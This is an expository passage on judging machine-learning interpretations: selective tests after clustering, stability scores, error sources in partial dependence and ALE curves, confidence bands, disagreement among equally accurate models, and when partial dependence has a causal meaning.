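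The method finds these data sets by pushing the two clusters together or pulling them apart along the line between their means, and working out when the algorithm would still return them. If the analyst in the example of 100 draws knows that the standard deviation is 1, the standard error is 0.2, and the difference of 1.6 is 8 standard errors, which looks overwhelming. But the point nearest to the boundary is typically only about 0.0125 away from it, so moving each half inward by more than that pushes points across the boundary and changes the clusters. These clusters can therefore arise only if their means are at least 1.575 apart. If the true means are equal, about 37% of the differences above 1.575 are also above 1.6, so the p-value is 0.37 and there is no evidence of two groups.

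Now suppose the means are 6 apart and no point is within 0.5 of the boundary. If the clusters are moved closer together, they keep the same points until their means are 5 apart. If the true means are equal, a difference between 5 and 6 is far more likely than one above 6, so the p-value is practically zero.

Chen and Witten applied the test to 1,000 immune cells of a single type, which k-means had divided into five clusters. The usual test found that all five clusters differed from one another, while the selective test found no significant differences. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters of the same species, the usual p-value was 0.004 and the selective one 0.59.

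The selective test can also miss real differences. Three pairs of penguin clusters contained different species and looked clearly separate, but their p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. The observed distances were close to the smallest that would have produced the same clusters, so the test had little power to detect a difference. A large p-value therefore doesn't prove that two clusters are the same.

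The test assumes normally distributed data with a known variance. Analysts can estimate the variance instead, and Gao and colleagues show that the test stays valid in large samples if the estimate is too high. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) covers the case of unknown variance, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) covers testing more than two clusters at once.

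A significant result is evidence that the average true values of two clusters differ, but it does not show that the clusters are distinct types with a gap between them. For example, if patients' true blood pressures range continuously from low to high, a "high" and a "low" cluster have different averages, so a significant result is correct even though there is no gap between the two groups.

### Why splitting the data does not help

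Splitting the data does not solve the problem, as Gao and colleagues and Chen and Witten both show. In this approach, the analyst clusters one half, assigns the other half to those clusters and runs the usual test on the second half. In the example, the first half gives a boundary near 0. The analyst then sorts the second half into draws below and above 0, and the means of these two groups again differ by about 1.6.

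Splitting the data works for trees that group data points by effects, because the tree assigns new points by their features and the analyst then tests their effects. It doesn't work for clusters, where the analyst uses the same features to assign the points and to test them.

Splitting the data is still useful for judging a description. A rule usually looks better on the data that produced it, so the analyst can search for the rule in one half and count the cluster members and outsiders it covers in the other. It is also valid to test whether the clusters differ on a variable that the clustering never used, such as survival after five years. But a difference in survival does not prove that the groups are separate, since cutting a continuous range of disease severity in two would also produce one.

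### Testing stability

Another check is whether the same clusters appear when the data change slightly:

1. Draw a random 80% of the data points and cluster them with the same settings.
2. For each original cluster, find the new cluster that shares the most members with it.
3. Divide the number of shared members by the number of points that belong to either cluster, counting only points in the subsample.
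4. Repeat this 100 times and average the result for each cluster.

If 40 members of an original cluster are in the subsample, and its best match has 42 members, including 36 of those 40, the score is 36/(40 + 42 − 36) = 78%. Reporting a score for each cluster is better than reporting an overall average, because a clustering can contain both solid and arbitrary groups.

A low score is good evidence against a cluster, but a high score is only weak evidence for it. For example, the clusters in the 100 draws from one normal distribution are very stable, even though there is only one group. The boundary stays close to 0 in every subsample, and only about 3% of the points change sides. In a round two-dimensional cloud, k-means could cut equally well in any direction, so the halves can change between subsamples and the score falls.

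To interpret a stability score, the analyst can simulate data with a single group, using the same number of points and the same means, variances and correlations as the real data. Clustering the simulated data in the same way shows how stable the clusters would be if there were no separate groups. In the one-dimensional example, the real and simulated scores would be about equal, so the high stability would not be evidence of separate groups.

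The rules need their own stability test, because a tree can change even when the clusters barely do. If the tree splits on only one of two nearly identical features, a reader could wrongly conclude that the other is unrelated to the cluster.

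## Checking the estimate, the model and the causal reading

Suppose an analyst uses a model to report that lowering blood pressure by 10 points would cut patients' risk of a stroke by 3 percentage points on average. This figure can be wrong in three ways. The analyst may have averaged over too few patients, so the model's average effect in the whole population differs from 3 percentage points. The model may have learned the relation between blood pressure and strokes badly. Or the model may describe the patients perfectly, but those with low blood pressure may have fewer strokes for another reason, such as exercise, so lowering it with a drug would reduce the risk by less.

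Averaging over more patients reduces the sampling error, and comparing several models can expose some of the model's mistakes, but neither helps with a claim about causes.

### Four sources of error in a curve

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error of PD and ALE curves into parts. They imagine an analyst who draws a new training set many times, trains a model on each and estimates its curve. The true curve is what the same method would give with unlimited data and the real relation between features and outcome in place of the model. At any value of the feature,

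expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the difference between the true curve and the average of the models' exact curves. A linear model of a curved relation has this bias however much data it gets.
- Model variance is how much the exact curves differ from one training set to the next.
- Estimation bias is a systematic difference between a model's exact curve and the curve that the analyst computes from a finite number of points.
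- Estimation variance is the random part of that difference.

For PD, the model bias at a given value is the bias of the predictions at that value, averaged over the other features. If a model's predictions are typically 2 too high for half of the patients and 2 too low for the rest, the errors cancel out in its PD curve. The model variance of PD is at most the average variance of the predictions, so a PD curve can be more reliable than the predictions it averages.

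The estimation variance of a PD curve at a given feature value is the variance of the ICE curves at that value, divided by the number of data points. After centring, the ICE curves differ only because of interactions. In the example f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3, the centred ICE curves of x3 equal 6·x1 at x3 = 2, with a standard deviation of 6. The centred PD curve therefore has a standard error there of 0.6 with 100 points and 0.06 with 10,000. The centred ICE curves of x2 are all identical, so a single data point gives its centred PD curve exactly.

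ALE needs more data because each of its averages uses only the points in one bin. Having few points per bin does little harm if the model is smooth, since the differences in prediction shrink as the bins get narrower, but the jumps in a tree-based model stay the same size. If half of the points in a bin jump by 1 and the rest don't change, the average rise has a standard error of 0.14 with 12 points and 0.35 with two, and these errors accumulate along the curve. ALE also has estimation bias, because bins of finite width blur the curve and an empty bin gives no estimate of the rise across it.

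### Training data or held-out data

Analysts disagree about which data points to average over. Some prefer the training data because there are more of them. Others prefer data held out from training, because an overfitted model has memorised noise in its training points. In theory, held-out data are better because they guarantee that a PD curve has no estimation bias.

Heiß and colleagues compared the options in three simulated settings. One was a short formula with two features correlated at 0.9, another was a standard test function called Friedman1, and the third was a physics formula for the interference of two waves. Each setting also had two features with no effect. They trained additive models with terms for pairs of features, and boosted trees, once with well-tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit. For samples of 1,250 and 10,000 points, they repeated everything 30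 times with new data and computed the curves in three ways:

1. Train on all points and average over the same points.
2. Train on 80% of the points and average over the other 20%.
3. Use cross-validation: divide the data into five parts, train on four, compute the curve on the fifth, repeat this for every part and average the five curves.

Any bias from using training data was negligible, even for the overfitted models. A likely explanation is that memorised noise pushes predictions up as often as down, so it adds to the variance of the curve more than to its bias. Sample size mattered much more. The table shows the variance of the curve of x1 for boosted trees on Friedman1 with 1,250 points:

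| Curve | Boosted trees | Training data | Held-out fifth | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Well tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PD | Overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE | Well tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE | Overfitted | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

The true curve rises by about 7, and a variance of 4.66 corresponds to a typical deviation of 2.2. With about 100 bins, the full sample has 12 or 13 points per bin, but the held-out fifth has only two or three and leaves about 8% of the bins empty. Cross-validation does better because it uses every point once and averages five models, which cancels some of their errors.

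Heiß and colleagues conclude that using training data is safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative, especially if the model may be overfitted. But in the setting with correlated features, the ALE curve of x1 for overfitted trees had a higher variance with cross-validation (0.15) than on training data (0.10). Cross-validation also describes the average of five models, so it doesn't suit an audit of the one model that a bank uses.

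Changing the data used for averaging cannot correct a model's bias. In the same correlated setting, the true PD curve of x1 is a straight line with a variance of 1. Well-tuned boosted trees gave PD curves with a mean squared error of about 0.3 whichever data were used, and nearly all of it was squared bias. Increasing the sample from 1,250 to 10,000 points only reduced the PD error on held-out data from 0.30 to 0.18, while the error of the ALE curve, measured against its own true curve, fell from 0.047 to 0.005. Extrapolation probably explains the difference, since it affects PD much more than ALE.

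The study covers only two kinds of model and at most seven features. Its theory does not cover training data, so the reassuring answer relies on the simulations. The ALE estimates were also unstable, and the estimation variance sometimes exceeded the total variance, which includes it.

The answer doesn't extend to permutation importance either, because that depends on the model's errors. Memorising noise reduces the errors on training data, so shuffling a useless feature can raise them and make the feature look important. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, boosted trees overfitted to 20 features unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance on new data correctly showed that none of them helped the predictions.

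### Confidence bands

A confidence band around a PD curve can describe one fixed model or the learning algorithm that produced it. For a fixed model, the standard error at each value of the feature is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the square root of the number of points. If the predictions for 400 patients have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.01 and the 95% band extends about 0.02 above and below the curve. Molnar (2022) recommends this band in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* when the model itself is the subject, as in an audit. The band does not show whether another sample of patients would have led to a different model.

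To include that uncertainty, the analyst trains the model m times on different samples of the data, computes each PD curve on the points left out, and averages the curves. The obvious variance for this average is V/m, where V is the variance of the m curves at a given value. But the samples overlap, so the curves are more alike than they would be with fresh data, and the band comes out too narrow. A correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 uses

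V · (1/m + c)

where c is the number of points used for each curve divided by the number used for training. With 15 refits that train on 63% of the data and use the rest for the curve, c is 0.58, and the band becomes about three times as wide.

Molnar tested the correction on simulated data. For random forests trained on bootstrap samples (rows drawn with replacement) of 100 points, the uncorrected 95% bands contained the correct value only 39% of the time, and the corrected bands 87% of the time, which is still too low. With 1,000 points, the correction raised the coverage of intervals for a linear model's permutation importance from 25% to 68%. Additional refits narrow the band without adding information, so coverage gets worse with more refits, and Molnar recommends using about 15.

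"Correct" here means the average curve the learning algorithm would produce, which may differ from the truth. In the correlated setting of Heiß and colleagues, the PD curves of the tuned trees varied around their average by only about 0.11, but the average was off by 0.54, so a narrow band around such a curve would be misleading. Bands also don't protect against deception. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that someone can build a model whose PD plots look neutral when its predictions are not.

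Testing many features produces false discoveries, as does trying many splits in a tree. With 50 independent tests of irrelevant features at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false discovery is 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.1% here. Molnar and colleagues ran a simulation with up to 1,000 features, of which only two mattered. The number of false discoveries grew considerably without the correction and stayed low with it. However, the stricter test misses more features with weak effects.

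### Errors of the model

A forward marginal effect for one data point has no estimation error, so any gap between it and the true effect comes from the model. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this with one feature, x, that ranges from −5 to 5. The true outcome is x when x is below 0 and 5·sin(2x) when x is above 0. For a step of 2 from x = −3, the true effect is 2, and the non-linearity measure is 1 because the relation is linear there.

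They then added noise to the outcome and trained a support vector machine, tuned in the usual way. Its predictions resembled the true function but also fit some of the noise and curved where the true relation is straight. The forward effects in that region were therefore no longer all equal to 2, and the non-linearity measure reflected curvature that exists only in the model.

Small errors in a model's predictions can mean large errors in their slopes. Adding 0.1·sin(50x) to a model changes each prediction by at most 0.1, which would hardly affect its measured accuracy, but changes the slope by up to 5. A forward effect over a stated step changes by at most 0.2, so forward effects are more reliable when the step is long compared with the oscillations.

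The basic check is the prediction error on new data. Molnar and colleagues trained three models on data from X1² + X2 − 5·X1·X2 plus noise. A linear regression had high training and test errors, and its PD curves were straight lines even for X1. A random forest had a low training error but a much higher test error, and its curves were jagged, especially at the ends. A support vector machine had low errors on both, and its curves came closest to the true curves. A low test error is not enough, because many of Apley's accurate neural networks still had badly wrong PD curves.

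### Models that are equally accurate

Suppose x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise with variance 1. Three models fit such data almost equally well:

| Model | Outcome variance explained | Effect of raising x1 by 1 | Effect of raising both by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 79.9% | 1 | 2 |
| 2·x1 | 79.5% | 2 | 2 |
| 2·x2 | 79.5% | 0 | 2 |

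With a few hundred data points, nobody could reliably tell which model is best. An analyst who trained the second model would report twice the true effect of x1, and one who trained the third would report no effect, even though each would be describing their own model correctly.

A collection of models with nearly equal accuracy is called a Rashomon set, a term from Leo Breiman. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the importance rankings of ten such models on the same data. One of the 20 features ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

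The direction of an effect can also depend on the model. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) predicted the fuel economy of 398 cars with a random forest, boosted trees and a Bayesian ensemble of trees. All three PD curves for acceleration showed a much smaller effect than appears in the raw data, but their trends differed. A report based on one algorithm would have stated a direction that the data do not establish.

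To report the range, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Train several kinds of model, including a simple one, and measure their errors on the same held-out data.
2. Keep every model whose error is within a margin of the best, such as 2%. Choose the margin before looking at the explanations.
3. Compute the same explanation for each remaining model on the same data points.
4. Draw the curves in one plot, and give the lowest and highest value of any effect that the text mentions.

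*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) uses PD curves in this way, treating agreement across the set as strong evidence of a real pattern and divergence as a sign that the data don't determine the effect. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) condenses the set into an average curve with an interval around it, and reports the share of the best model's curve that lies inside the interval. For the surface area of buildings in a data set on energy efficiency, this share was 90%, so the best model was fairly typical of the set.

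The average curve should be shown with the individual curves, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. The interval covers only the models that the analyst trained, and the curves of other equally accurate models could fall outside it. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if the models are similar. For example, three tree-based models can all make the same mistake beyond the range of their training data, because they all predict constant values there.

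If the curves differ, the analyst can look for a change in the features that has the same effect in every model. In the table, raising both features together has an effect of 2 in every model. *Position* (2024) suggests choosing among equally good models by other criteria, such as agreement with expert knowledge or less discrimination. This is a sensible way to choose a model to use, but it does not show that the chosen model's explanation is true.

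### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Even a perfect model describes only how the outcome varies with the features in the data. A causal effect is how the outcome would change if someone intervened and changed a feature. Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for PD is the same as the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

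E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C]

The left side is the average outcome Y if someone set X to x for everybody, and C stands for the other features. If the model predicts the expected outcome correctly, the right side is the PD curve of X. The formula is valid under two conditions:

1. X does not affect any of the features in C.
2. The features in C account for every common cause of X and Y. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, they must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

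The data must also contain different values of X for each kind of case. Otherwise the average relies on extrapolation.

A small example shows what happens when a model omits a common cause of its input and the outcome. Let Z be the severity of a patient's illness, measured from its average. Severity determines the length of the hospital stay, Y = 2Z, and influences how many tests the doctors order, X = Z + noise. Z and the noise are independent with variance 1. If X is the model's only input, high values due to severity can't be distinguished from those due to noise. The best estimate of Z is then X/2, so the best prediction of Y is X. The PD and ALE curves rise by 1 for each unit of X, and the forward marginal effect of a one-unit increase is also 1, even though ordering fewer tests would not shorten anyone's stay.

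This model predicts as well as any model could from X alone, and more data would not change it. If the table includes Z, the model becomes 2Z and the PD curve of X is correctly flat. A noisy measurement of Z removes only part of the false effect. With W = Z + E, where E is another independent noise term of variance 1, the best prediction is (2/3)·X + (2/3)·W, so X still has a false effect of 0.67.

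Molnar and colleagues built a similar case with five features. A linear model explained 94% of the variation in the outcome and gave all five features coefficients between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value, although three of the features do not cause the outcome. A predictive model uses whatever carries information about the outcome, including its consequences. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimate may be good, but raising a student's grade would not change how long the student had studied.

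### Intermediate variables

Including more features can also hide a real effect. Suppose X is now the dose of a drug, M is the amount of it in the blood, and Y is the strength of a side effect. X has variance 2, M = X/2 plus noise with variance 1/2, and Y = 2M. One more unit of X raises M by half a unit on average, and so raises Y by 1. A model trained on both features learns Y = 2M, and its PD curve for X is flat because PD changes X while keeping each person's M fixed. Here X affects M, which violates the condition that X must not affect the other features.

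| What causes what | PD slope of X, model with X only | PD slope of X, model with both features | Effect of changing X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity causes tests and stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose causes blood level, which causes side effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these variances, X, M and Y have the same joint distribution as X, Z and Y in the hospital example, so any learning algorithm would produce the same models from either dataset. An analyst can decide which model to use only by knowing how tests, drugs and bodies work.

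The flat curve in the drug example correctly shows that the dose has zero direct effect, which is the part of its effect that does not pass through the blood level. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PD plots show direct effects on the model's predictions. It also proposes a plot of the total effect, which lets the features that depend on X change as well. In the example, the analyst would set a new dose, recalculate M from M = X/2 + noise and give both values to the model. The resulting curve has the correct slope of 1. The method requires the equation for M, which analysts often don't know.

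When a grid of PD plots has one panel per feature, the panels therefore rarely all have the same causal meaning. In the drug example, the panel for M shows its total effect, 2, while the panel for X shows only a direct effect. The analyst has to check the conditions separately for each feature.

Total and direct effects can have opposite signs. Zhao and Hastie studied how house values in Boston depend on the distance to five employment centres. In the raw data, values rise with distance. They argue that location is unlikely to be a result of the other features, such as crime, and read the rise as the total effect of distance. When the other features are held fixed, a random forest's predictions fall with distance, mainly very close to the centres. They interpret this to mean that people pay more to live near the centre if everything else is equal, but that other things, such as crime, usually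 differ. They say that these causal assumptions are their own judgement.

Zhao and Hastie also describe a medical case in which ignoring the distinction could have led to deaths. A model trained on data from pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The pattern was real, because the hospital had a policy of sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Anyone using the model to decide who could safely go home would have discharged patients who survived only because of that treatment.

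A feature that both X and the outcome affect is even more harmful, because including it can make X appear to affect the outcome when it doesn't. If X and Y are unrelated and C = X + Y, a model given X and C predicts Y perfectly as C − X. The PD curve of X then falls by 1 for each unit increase in X. Including every available column as a model input is therefore not a safe way to account for common causes.

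For these reasons, Zhao and Hastie say that PD curves can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Elsewhere in the Boston analysis, predicted house values hardly changed as air pollution rose to about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then dropped. Under their assumptions, this could mean that buyers ignore pollution below that level. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a common cause missing from the data.

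### What to report

Molnar and colleagues advise analysts to state the purpose of an interpretation in detail before starting, and observe that this often does not happen. A reader can judge an explanation if the report also gives:

- whether the claim is about the model, the pattern in the data, or the effect of an intervention
- the model's error on new data, next to that of a simple model
- which data points entered the averages and how many there were, including the number per bin for ALE
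- how strongly the features depend on one another, and how many points the analyst left out to avoid extrapolation
- a confidence band, with a note on whether it covers one model or repeated training
- the range of the effect across models of similar accuracy
- the number of features tested, and any correction for it
- for a causal claim, the assumed diagram of causes, including known common causes that nobody measured
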